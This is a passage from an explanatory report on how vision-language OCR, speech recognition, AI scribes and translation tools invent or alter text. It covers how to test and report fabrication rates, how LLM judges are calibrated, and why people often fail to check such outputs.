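GPT-4o scored 30.2 out of 100 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0. A small model that the researchers trained for the task scored 58.1. These scores measure how closely the answers match the correct text, not how often the models invent content. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters (22.8) than on unclear ones (36.1), so something besides guessing must have lowered its score, perhaps the unusual answer format. The models are also old now. The most useful result is that training can teach a model to leave gaps.

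Blank pages are a simpler test. Poznanski and colleagues found that a bug had removed every blank page from the training data of an earlier olmOCR model, which then invented text when given one. They fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its overall benchmark score stayed at 78.5. A buyer who compared only the scores would not have known that one version invented text on blank pages.

### Fewer errors or more visible ones

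VLMs are much more accurate than traditional systems on difficult pages. On half of the Uruguayan pages, docTR got at least a quarter of the words wrong, so someone searching its text for a name could easily miss the relevant document. Qwen 3.6 had a median error rate of one word in twenty. Traditional systems can also be very inaccurate in some languages. On FaithC4's unaltered Korean pages, Tesseract had a word error rate of 40%, compared with 4% for olmOCR-2-7B.

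But a traditional system's mistakes are more likely to be obvious. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that when VLMs replaced words in old Greek and Arabic books, the replacements were more often real words than those from traditional systems. A VLM is usually the better choice for a search index, where a false name mostly just wastes the searcher's time. For text that people will quote or use as evidence, a VLM's output is a good first draft, but someone still has to compare the names, dates and numbers with the page.

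Using a recognizer trained on similar documents may make the choice unnecessary. In the same study, versions of the Kraken recognizer trained on such books had a median CER of 3.1% in Arabic, against 10.5% for the best VLM, and tied with the best VLM in Greek at 4.1%. Training a recognizer requires correctly transcribed pages, and preparing them may not be worthwhile for a small collection.

Using a language model to correct the finished text is a riskier remedy if the model can't see the page. In that study, it improved the output of four of seven systems in Greek but worsened the output of six of seven in Arabic.

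Context gives little help in predicting the next character of a code or serial number. Lee and colleagues tested how well models could find ten-character product codes in 150 real documents. Systems that first transcribed the page and then passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrong codes, of 93.5%. The median was 68.6% for VLMs that extracted the codes directly from the image. All of the direct models were small, so Claude may account for part of the difference. The best transcriber in the first group was also a VLM, which suggests that separating transcription from extraction helps regardless of the type of recognizer.

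### A test procedure

The numbers below are suggestions for one language and one type of document.

| Pages | Number | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary documents, chosen at random | 100 | Any text without a counterpart on the page, and missing text |
| Clean pages with about 40 altered words each, beside unaltered copies | 50 pairs | Restored words, and new errors in the words nobody altered |
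| Blank pages, including some with stains, punch holes or print showing through | 100 | Any text |
| Legible pages with some areas covered or blurred beyond reading | 50 | Words in the ruined areas instead of a gap or a mark |
| Lists of names, including rare ones and near-duplicates | 30 | Added, missing, swapped or "corrected" names |
| Forms and tables with check digits or column totals | 50 | Changed digits |
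| Pages with rows of dots or repeated entries | 20 | Loops, and a missing remainder of the page |

Only the first row can show how often the tool fails in ordinary use. The altered words should include many with four to seven letters, and some misspelled names. Fifty pages with 40 altered words each contain 2,000 words that the tool could silently correct. A tool that restores 2.8% of them would restore about 56. The results should give restored words as a share of all altered words, to avoid the confusion over the 58.6%. If the tool produces no text from any of the 100 blank pages, its true failure rate could still be about 3%.

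A check digit is a digit that makes the whole number satisfy a rule. In a 13-digit book number, the digits are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, and the results must add up to a multiple of ten. For 9780306406157, the total is 100. If a tool reads the first 6 as an 8, the total becomes 102, which breaks the rule. The rule catches any single wrong digit, but two errors can cancel out. A few test numbers should have deliberately wrong check digits, to test whether the tool copies them as printed. Most prices and dates have no check digit, so a person has to compare them with the page.

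Two people should independently transcribe the test pages from the paper originals or an uncompressed scan, keeping every misprint, and then resolve any differences between their transcripts. The prompt also affects the results, so the test is worth running both with the product's normal instruction and with one that forbids corrections and asks for a mark where text is unreadable.

Each page should also go through a traditional recognizer. *When Low CER is Not Enough* suggests that the two kinds of system may fail in different places, though nobody has confirmed this. On poor scans, they will disagree about so many words that checking all of them takes too long. A reviewer can start with these differences:

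- text from the VLM where the traditional system found no writing
- names and numbers that appear in only one version
- lists with different numbers of entries
- ordinary words from the VLM where the traditional system has something misspelled

A second VLM can help detect guesses in the ruined areas, because two models that are guessing will often write different words. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may replace the same misprint with the same correct word. Repeated runs of one model can also differ. Like Whisper, olmOCR 2 adds randomness when its output goes wrong, in this case when it fails to stop, so the pages it handles worst are also the most likely to change between runs.

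## Turning test results into a comparable rate

Most published results for these tools are averages such as word error rate (WER), which can't show whether a tool invents content. Suppose a correct transcript has 1,500 words. An invented 15-word sentence counts as 15 errors and raises the WER by one percentage point. Leaving out 15 filler words such as "um" raises it by the same amount, although hardly any reader would miss them.

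A high word error rate (WER) can be just as misleading. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small version of Whisper transcribed "hungry action hippos fruit" as "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?" The WER is 75%, but the errors are all mishearings rather than invented content.

WER can also misrank tools by how often they invent text. On earnings-call recordings that Barański and colleagues chose because they were difficult, Nvidia's Parakeet and a modified Whisper called CrisperWhisper had similar WERs, 42.9% and 41.1%, but Parakeet invented text in 33.7% of the segments and CrisperWhisper in 21.4%. The smaller Canary model had by far the highest WER, 110.5%, yet invented text less often than Parakeet. It got stuck in loops more often than the other models, which probably inflated its WER.

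Character error rate has the same weakness. *When Low CER is Not Enough* cites earlier research in which errors in names greatly harmed document searches but added little to the error rate.

### What to report instead

A test report should give:

- fabrications per document, and per hour for audio
- the share of documents with at least one fabrication
- the share of fabrications with serious consequences
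- errors in names, numbers, drugs and negations, each as a share of the times they occur in the source
- the median document and the worst ones
- omissions, counted separately

The fourth item matters because these words are a small part of any text. If a 1,500-word transcript has 60 drug names and the tool gets three wrong, those errors affect 5% of the drug names but add only 0.2 percentage points to the word error rate (WER).

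The scribe census shows why the median and the worst cases belong in the report. Fox and colleagues upheld an average of 1.09 findings per note, but the median was zero and the worst note had 18. All 618 findings came from 177 notes, an average of 3.5 each, though some findings describe the same error.

The share with serious consequences depends on a written scale. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the census, two AI models graded the importance of the same details without a scale. Their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a written scale, though they also graded a larger set of details.

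### From segments to whole recordings

Studies often report failures per segment, but users want to know about whole recordings. If each segment fails with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n segments is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the 2023 study of Whisper, 1.4% of segments contained invented text, and a segment lasted about ten seconds. A 15-minute recording has 90 segments, so the chance that at least one contains invented text is 1 − 0.986⁹⁰, or 72%. For someone who transcribes a recording only once, the single-run rate of 1.2% applies, which gives 66%.

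Failures aren't independent, because segments of one recording share a speaker, a microphone and a room, and a loop can spread from one segment to the next. Suppose failures always affected five segments in a row. The recording would then have 18 chances to fail instead of 90, and at a 1.4% failure rate the probability of at least one invention would be 22%. The average number of failed segments per recording would be the same, but fewer recordings would contain any.

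The census allows a rough check of the independence assumption. Its 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, or 0.47 per note. If these errors were scattered at random, about 37% of the notes would have at least one, compared with the 31.3% that did. The assumption was therefore only moderately wrong for these notes, but it could be much further off for a tool that loops.

### Why a rate doesn't carry over to other material

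Zolkepli's search for obvious failures found them in 54.7% of clips from unedited YouTube audio, 2.94% from meetings recorded with distant microphones, 0.05% from parliamentary speeches and 0.01% from carefully prepared read speech. A vendor could honestly report any of these rates, depending on which audio it tested.

The same collection can produce very different rates. Zolkepli's search found failures in 0.39% of clips from a set of earnings calls. Barański and colleagues used the same calls, but their annotators looked for inventions of every kind and found a rate of at least 1.5% in Whisper large-v3's transcripts.

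Separate rates for each kind of material are more useful than one overall rate, because buyers can weight them to match their own work. In the census, 43.4% of the notes from UK consultations with actors failed, as did 28.3% of those from US appointments. A clinic whose work was 80% like the first group and 20% like the second would expect about 40% of its notes to fail (0.8 × 43.4% + 0.2 × 28.3%), rather than the overall 31.3%.

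### How many items to test

A test without a single failure doesn't prove that the tool never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is approximately 3 divided by n:

| Items tested, with no failures | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
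| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits assume that the reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only half, finding no failures in 300 items is compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

Very small tests are nearly useless. A tool that fails on 31.3% of notes has a 47% chance of completing a two-recording test, such as Ontario's, without a failure (0.687 × 0.687). With eight recordings, the chance drops to just under 5%.

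Comparing two tools takes more material. A tester needs about 290 notes from each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 20% and 30%. Running the same consultations through both tools usually reduces the number of notes needed, because hard consultations then affect both.

The items also have to be reasonably independent. Three hundred segments from three recordings show how a system handles three speakers but give little evidence about anyone else. Fox and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole consultations. A program drew 142 consultations at random from the 142 in the study, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and calculated the rate. It did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

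Resampling made little difference to the interval for the share of failing notes, but it doubled the width of the interval for the share of suspected errors that the panel upheld. The panel upheld 10.5% of the suspected errors it reviewed. The interval for that figure is 9.7% to 11.3% if all the suspected errors are treated as independent, and 8.9% to 12.1% with resampling.

### How an LLM judge works

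Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so many testers use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the source supports an output. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe one that checks summaries of hospital stays:

1. A language model splits the summary into single claims.
2. A search program finds up to 50 related facts in the patient's record.
3. The judge receives one claim and these facts, with instructions to treat the facts as true. It answers "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" and gives a reason. A partly supported claim counts as "Not Supported".

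The prompt also contains three worked examples. The judge treats the record as correct, so it will approve a claim that repeats an old mistake from the record. The first step can also go wrong. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out, and the model produced the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes.

According to Fox and colleagues, the judge's best configuration in the final 2026 version of the study agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of claims. In the 2025 version, the clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician, because the 93.2% measures agreement with the majority vote of three clinicians, which evens out individual mistakes, while the 88.5% measures agreement between individuals. The units also differed in the 2025 version. The judge's best result, 92.7%,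 was for whole sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5% was for single claims, on which the judge scored 88.8%.

High overall agreement can also hide poor detection. If 90% of the claims in a summary are supported, a judge that approves every claim will be right 90% of the time and catch no fabrications. People also disagree about the hard cases. Clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time on claims that at least one of them marked "Not Supported", though that figure is low partly because it leaves out every claim that all three accepted.

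LLM judges that grade a whole summary are fast. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes one that took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. Its scores agreed well with clinicians' (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But an overall quality score doesn't show whether the judge would detect one invented dose.

### Why judges miss omissions

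In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues used 500 pairs of clinical notes to measure how much harder omissions are for LLM judges to detect than other errors. The notes in each pair were identical except that one had a fact added, altered or removed. Eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model, rated the notes. The researchers calculated how often each version rated the flawed note lower, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 50%. This rate was 79% to 94% when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when one had been removed.

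In practice, a reviewer has only one note and no perfect copy to compare it with. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on both accuracy and completeness, the judge flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the question and taking votes from repeated runs didn't solve the problem.

The likely reason is that "Is anything missing?" gives the model no particular text to check. The researchers got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note:

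| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the scored judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate program steps that list and check facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt with the same procedure | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt cost about a tenth as much per note as the separate steps, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section left out a finding that the conclusion mentioned.

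The eight judges ran without extended reasoning to keep costs down. One of the same designs did better with a Gemini model whose reasoning could not be turned off, flagging about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. It was still much better at finding added or altered facts than missing ones.

### Calibrating a judge on human labels

A judge's error rates on a public benchmark may not apply to a buyer's documents. When Fox and colleagues moved their judges from the benchmark to notes from commercial scribes, none of the thresholds for flagging a note carried over. Testers therefore need to compare the judge's decisions with people's on a sample of the output they want to measure.

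The sample has to include claims that the judge approved. In this invented example, a judge checks 10,000 claims and flags 800. Reviewers who can't see its verdicts then check 200 of the flagged claims and 400 of the others, drawn at random:

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Checked by people | Fabricated in the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 320 |
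| Approved | 9,200 | 400 | 4 (1%) | 92 |

An estimated 412 claims are fabricated, a rate of 4.1%, which is about half the 8% that the judge flagged. The judge caught 320 of the 412, or 78%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the approved claims, because finding four fabrications in a sample of 400 is consistent with about 36 to 234 among all the approved claims. If the reviewers have time for more checks, it is best spent on approved claims.

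The labels also need care. For *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the dataset that accompanies the VeriFact study, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians label each claim and took the majority verdict. When all three disagreed, two more clinicians labeled the claim, and a group discussion settled any remaining disagreement. In the 2025 version of the dataset, the first round took 1,618 hours for 13,290 claims, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that speed, two people each labeling all 600 claims in the example would need about 50 hours in total.

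Testers who use labels to improve the judge's prompt need a second set of labeled documents, with none from the first, to measure the result. They should also recalibrate after any change to the judge, the tool or the type of document.

Running a judge repeatedly is no substitute for human labels. When rerun on the same note, the eight judges in the omission study gave the same verdict in 93.2% of cases, but they consistently missed omissions. The VeriFact judge happened to agree with clinicians at the same rate, but the omission study's figure measures only consistency.

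### Fabrication rates for speech recognition

Researchers have proposed several replacements for WER in speech recognition. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), from AssemblyAI, defines a fabrication rate as the number of times per hour that a transcript has at least N inserted or substituted words in a row. This rate is easy to calculate, but it can count a badly misheard sentence as a fabrication and miss an invented "thank you".

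Atwany and colleagues proposed the hallucination error rate, the share of recordings whose transcripts an LLM judge labels as hallucinations. Their judge was GPT-4o mini, which later did poorly on the earnings calls. They compared it with human reviewers only on transcripts with a WER above 60%, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well it detects inventions in otherwise accurate transcripts.

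*Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026) uses the same name for a different quantity, the number of unsupported words relative to the length of the correct transcript. The bread recording shows how much this matters. Its six spoken words led to a transcript with nine invented ones:

| Measure | Result for the bread recording |
|---|---|
| Fabrication rate, with N = 5 | One event |
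| Hallucination error rate, by recording | 100%, if the judge recognizes the invention |
| Hallucination error rate, by word | 9 / 6, or 150% |

A fourth measure, the semantic hallucination score, comes from a 2025 benchmark called SHALLOW and estimates how far a transcript's meaning departs from the correct text. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) used this measure but calculated it with multilingual models instead of the original ones, so its scores aren't directly comparable with SHALLOW's.

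Some researchers use these measures, but they haven't settled on one, and the main public rankings of commercial services still use WER. A buyer who sees a "hallucination error rate" has to ask what the vendor counted and what they divided that count by.

### A reporting template

A score is hard to use without its method. In a review of scribe evaluations, Ekstrom did not count a vendor's "note quality score" as an assessment if the vendor had not disclosed how it was calculated.

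The reference is part of the method, and it can itself be wrong. In the omission study, Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note.

The last column of this template uses the scribe census as an example:

| Item | What to state | Scribe census |
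|---|---|---|
| System | Product, model, version, settings and test dates | Three unnamed scribes, June and August 2026, versions unknown |
| Data | Number and type of items, how the testers chose them, and separate rates for each type | 565 notes from 142 mock or scripted consultations; 13.5% to 43.4% by source |
| Reference | What the reviewers checked the output against | The transcript |
| Unit | What counts as one failure, and the total it is divided by | A note with at least one upheld error of any kind, out of all notes |
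| Review standard | The exact instruction, including what to do in doubtful cases | Reject a suspected error when in doubt |
| Reviewer | People or models, and how well they agree with independent human labels | Two AI models, with a third for ties; clinicians checked 33 of the 618 upheld findings |
| Missed errors | Share of known errors that the reviewers caught | Not measured |
| Result and interval | The rate, its 95% interval and how the testers calculated it | 31.3% (27.0% to 35.6%), resampling whole consultations |
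| Spread | Median and worst case | Median 0 findings per note, maximum 18 |

Two products' rates are comparable only if the other rows match closely. In the census, changing the review standard alone moved the share of upheld errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. If two vendors used different standards, a buyer can have the same reviewers check a sample of each product's output under one written rule.

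## Why people check less when a task looks mechanical

The harm done by an AI tool's errors depends on how often they occur and on whether readers catch them. Many products rely on readers to catch mistakes, but readers often miss them. One possible explanation is that transcription, translation, summarization and text recognition look mechanical. On this view, people check the output of these tools less than a chatbot's answer because they believe the tools don't write anything of their own.

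For this explanation to hold, all of the following have to be true:

- People see these tasks as mechanical.
- They trust a machine more with a task that looks mechanical or objective than with one that seems to need judgment.
- The more they trust a tool, the less they check its output.
- When they check less, more fabrications get through.

Even if every claim is true, the overall effect could be small. Suppose the last three relationships each had a correlation of 0.3, and the effect passed only along this chain. The correlation between how mechanical a task looks and how many fabrications get through would then be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03.

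No published experiment appears to compare how carefully people check transcripts, translations, summaries or scanned text with how carefully they check a chatbot's answers. The available studies each test part of the explanation, mostly with other kinds of software.

### Trust in machines for different tasks

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, had 228 people in the US each read about a workplace decision by either a manager or an algorithm, then rate how much they trusted the decision-maker to decide well, from 1 (no trust at all) to 7 (extreme trust). Lee classed two of the tasks as needing mechanical skills and two as needing human skills. In a pilot test, 21 people had expected algorithms to be slightly better at the mechanical tasks and humans to be better at the others.

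| Task | Skills needed | Trust in the manager | Trust in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work in a factory | Mechanical | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling shifts in a coffee shop | Mechanical | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | Human | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating call center staff | Human | 5.00 | 2.48 |

On the mechanical tasks, people trusted the algorithm about as much as they trusted a manager, and the differences between the two were not statistically significant. One participant gave a reason close to the belief in question, that the algorithm "is merely following a set of instructions".

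But the last column matters most because the hypothesis is about trust in machines across different tasks, and that column supports the hypothesis only partly. The scheduling algorithm got a lower rating than the hiring algorithm, probably because the worker in the scheduling story had only a few hours' notice of a shift. The least trusted algorithm analyzed the content and tone of recorded phone calls, and most participants doubted that software could judge tone of voice or human interaction. An AI scribe also has to make sense of a conversation, so its work may not look mechanical to everyone.

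Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, also found that people relied on algorithms more for tasks that seemed objective, meaning based on measurable facts, than for tasks that seemed to depend on opinion or intuition. They ran four lab studies with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000. In one of the field studies, people clicked about equally often on advertisements for financial advice from an algorithm and from a human. For dating advice, they clicked significantly less often on the advertisements for an algorithm.

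Researchers can also change how a single task looks, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing different tasks. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the research, describes two Facebook advertisements for the same algorithmic dating advice. The one that presented objective data as the best way to choose a partner got more clicks.

Another of the experiments suggests that the pattern may have weakened since. Participants predicted a stock index and could rely on an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019) reports that describing the task as objective or subjective affected how much people relied on the algorithm, except among participants who had read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Most people have now seen chatbots do such things. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), Antoniou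 had participants evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions and varied what they knew about the source. Participants did not systematically favor the human answers. If people now trust chatbots with subjective questions too, looking mechanical may add little to their trust in a conversion tool.

These studies measured ratings, clicks and the use of advice. Someone can trust a tool enough to use it and still read its output carefully.

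### Trust and checking

The most direct evidence on checking comes from a Romanian hospital, where Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed 126 staff in early 2026 for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026). The 56 who used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week said they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI's documents line by line. Those who trusted the output more tended to check less (correlation −0.31).

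The direction of the effect is uncertain. Trust may lead people to skip checks, but people who check more may also find more errors and so trust the tool less. The figures are the users' own estimates, and some users may have overstated how much they check.

The survey also suggests that knowing a tool composes text doesn't necessarily make people careful. Nearly nine in ten of the regular users used ChatGPT, and 73.2% were concerned about factual errors. Almost two-thirds had already come across an error that could have affected a patient. They still left about three in ten documents without a line-by-line check.

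Some users of AI scribes, however, say they correct a great deal. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK general practitioners who use scribes, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documents. Nearly all documents were corrected by 41%, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten junior doctors who had tried a scribe on simulated ward rounds. One said, "It's not at the level that you could trust it solely." These doctors had seen the scribe make mistakes, so their views are weak evidence about people who have never noticed one. A doctor can also correct a note without checking its facts, for example by rewriting clumsy sentences and leaving an invented examination in place.

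AI-drafted replies to patients are more like a chatbot's answers, and clinicians change or ignore most of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that nearly all the drafts in real-world pilots needed editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts.

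Clinicians may ignore drafts for simpler reasons than being more careful with composed text. The New York system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, described in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026), found that drafts often missed the clinical context. Neither result measures whether clinicians noticed the factual errors in the drafts they did send.

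### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite having such evidence. For the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

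| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did best, but they still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The figures don't show how many of those 12 cases they would have misjudged without a suggestion. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than real systems, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The study is strong evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it doesn't establish how often this happens at work.

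Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment with nine readers. Some brain scans had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false findings. Very experienced readers did so 19 times under both conditions.

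Missing suggestions can also mislead people. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. An omission in a clinical note is similar in that nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look.

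Rating a mammogram takes expert judgment, so people can follow a machine even when a task doesn't look mechanical. The radiologists also accepted the wrong answer even though they had looked at the source, the image itself. The hypothesis about mechanical tasks concerns people who never open the source, but getting users of conversion tools to open it may not be enough to make them catch errors.

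Lower trust may not be enough either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Beliefs about the source made little difference there, although the mechanical-task hypothesis assumes that such beliefs matter.

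A trial with a language model supports the same conclusion. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, so they presumably knew that such models can make things up. The researchers planted serious errors in the model's suggestions for three of six cases, and physicians who could consult these suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who got error-free ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

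Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, found that evaluations of AI scribes in use have concentrated on time and workload, not on whether clinicians catch errors in the notes. Someone who never opens the source will miss most believable inventions, but it is unknown how many more clinicians would catch by checking twice as much.

### What it costs to check

People may also skip checks because checking is slow or impossible, whatever they think the tool does. The checking times in this table are estimated minimums for a 1,500-word source, assuming that people speak at 150 words a minute and carefully compare texts at 200 words a minute.

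| Output | What checking requires | Minimum time | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The recording | 10 minutes, the length of the audio | Someone who understands the language, the accents and any technical terms |
| Translation | The original text | 15 minutes to read both versions | Someone who reads both languages well |
| Summary of 150 words | The complete source | 8 minutes, plus time to search for each claim | Someone who also knows which facts matter |
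| Recognized text | The page, or an accurate image of it | 15 minutes to compare them | Almost anyone who reads the script |

Of these tasks, summarization comes closest to being as much work to check as to do, because the reader has to go through the whole source. The eight-minute estimate is low for long or technical sources. At the pace of the clinicians in the VeriFact study, checking a hospital summary with 60 claims would take two and a half hours.

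Typing a transcript by hand takes much longer than listening to the recording, so the tool saves time even if someone checks everything. But a ten-minute check can feel long when the transcript took seconds to produce. With translation, the main obstacle to checking is that most users can't read the original.

Sometimes the person responsible for checking doesn't have access to the source. Nabla's product erased its recordings, and the California physicians reviewed their AI notes from memory hours later. A junior doctor interviewed by Bracken and colleagues suggested having one intern check and print the notes to free the others for urgent work. That intern might not have been at every patient's bedside, and couldn't tell from the notes alone what the doctors had said.

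Skipping checks can be sensible when errors are rare. In the large study of translations into eleven common languages, linguists confirmed severe failures in about one of every 3,000 sentences. At the reading speed in the table, comparing a 20-word sentence with its translation takes 12 seconds, so a checker would spend about ten hours for each severe failure found. In the census of scribe notes, nearly a third of the notes had at least one error that still counted as an error after skeptical review. If people skip checks because finding an error takes too long, we would expect them to check scribe notes much more than translations, at least once they know the error rates.

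Sánchez hypothesizes that a version of this explanation applies to AI in diagnosis. A doctor can quickly inspect a spot that the software marks on an image, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial results fit this hypothesis, although the trials did not vary the effort needed for checking. AI support improved detection in mammography and colonoscopy, but access to GPT-4 did not improve physicians' scores on difficult written cases (76% with it, 74% without). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians were apparently poor at judging when to accept its advice.

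There is limited evidence that easier access to the source helps. In the pilot study in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, summaries linked key details to the original records. Physicians who relied on them often reviewed charts faster, with no loss of accuracy. Links help less with omissions, because a missing fact has no link. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also describes missing information as harder to detect than hallucinations.

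### Fluent text, rare errors and priming

A reader who can't check the source may judge a translation by how well it reads. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested this with 89 people in the US. Each participant saw five machine translations of news passages, one at a time, and rated their trust in the system before and after seeing a human translation of the same passage. Everyone got the same good translations except in fourth place:

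- 29 people saw another good translation.
- 32 saw one that read badly but kept more of the meaning.
- 28 saw one that read fairly well but had the wrong meaning.

The badly written translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though trust recovered with the next good translation. The misleading translation had no significant effect on trust compared with the good one. After participants saw the correct version, their trust in the misleading translation rose from 3.00 to 3.11, a difference that could be due to chance.

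The result fits the idea that people believe fluent text, but the evidence is weak. The study used only one example of each kind of error, and a modest drop in trust could easily go undetected in a group of 28. Half of the otherwise attentive readers misunderstood the badly written passage, so their reactions may reflect confusion more than clumsy style. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants noticed that the human translation differed in meaning. If participants didn't notice, showing them the correct text was not enough to make them compare it.

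People may also check less because errors are rare. Someone who has read hundreds of correct sentences may start to skim and miss the one that is wrong. Experiments seldom make errors this rare. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how a high share of cancers affects radiologists, using a set in which half of the mammograms showed cancer. In ordinary screening, well under 1% do. Frequent errors in an experiment may make participants more alert, in which case people at work would miss a larger share of errors than participants do.

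A reviewer who reads an invented phrase in a transcript before playing a noisy recording may seem to hear it, because the text has primed them to expect those words. They would then honestly report that the passage was correct. This effect would be strongest in unclear passages, where a speech recognizer also relies most on its learned expectations of which words are likely.

Fluency affects chatbots as much as conversion tools, so it alone can't explain why people would check conversion tools less. The rarity of errors could explain it if people run into mistakes more often with chatbots. They would then be more alert when using a chatbot, even if they had no particular belief about which tool composes its text.

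### Which explanation fits best

The best-supported finding is that people tend to accept a plausible suggestion when they have no easy way to tell that it is wrong. Several experiments have found this among both experts and beginners, and with advice from both humans and machines. The finding better explains why people miss errors when they check than why they don't check at all.

The effort of checking and the lack of a source to check against are the more convincing explanations for skipped checks. They can lead people to skip a check without any mistaken belief, and in some products they make a proper check impossible. Most of the evidence is indirect, though, because the studies did not vary the effort of checking while keeping everything else the same.

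People may check the output of conversion tools less partly because they believe these tools compose nothing. Experiments support the claim that people rely more on algorithms for objective tasks, but the only evidence that people who trust a tool check it less is one correlation among 56 people, most of whom used a chatbot. Nobody seems to have established how many users believe that conversion tools compose nothing. The belief is probably more common among occasional users of a transcription app than among doctors who correct its notes every day.

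An experiment could separate these explanations by giving all participants the same meeting transcript, seeded with errors, and access to the recording. Half would read that a speech-to-text program had converted the recording, and half that an AI assistant had listened to it and written the text. Within each half, some could click on a sentence to hear it, while others would have to find the passage in one long audio file. Participants would mark the errors they found, and the software would log which passages they played, to distinguish people who never listened from those who listened and missed the error. At the end, participants would say whether they thought the tool could have added anything of its own, to check whether the two descriptions had changed their beliefs.

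| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| People believe the tool composes nothing | Those who read about a speech-to-text program play fewer passages, even when playing one takes a single click |
| Checking costs too much | Single-click playback increases checking under both descriptions |
| People believe fluent text | They play passages with clumsy errors more often than passages with smooth ones |
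| Rare errors escape notice | People miss a larger share when one passage in 200 is wrong than when one in ten is, even among the passages they play |
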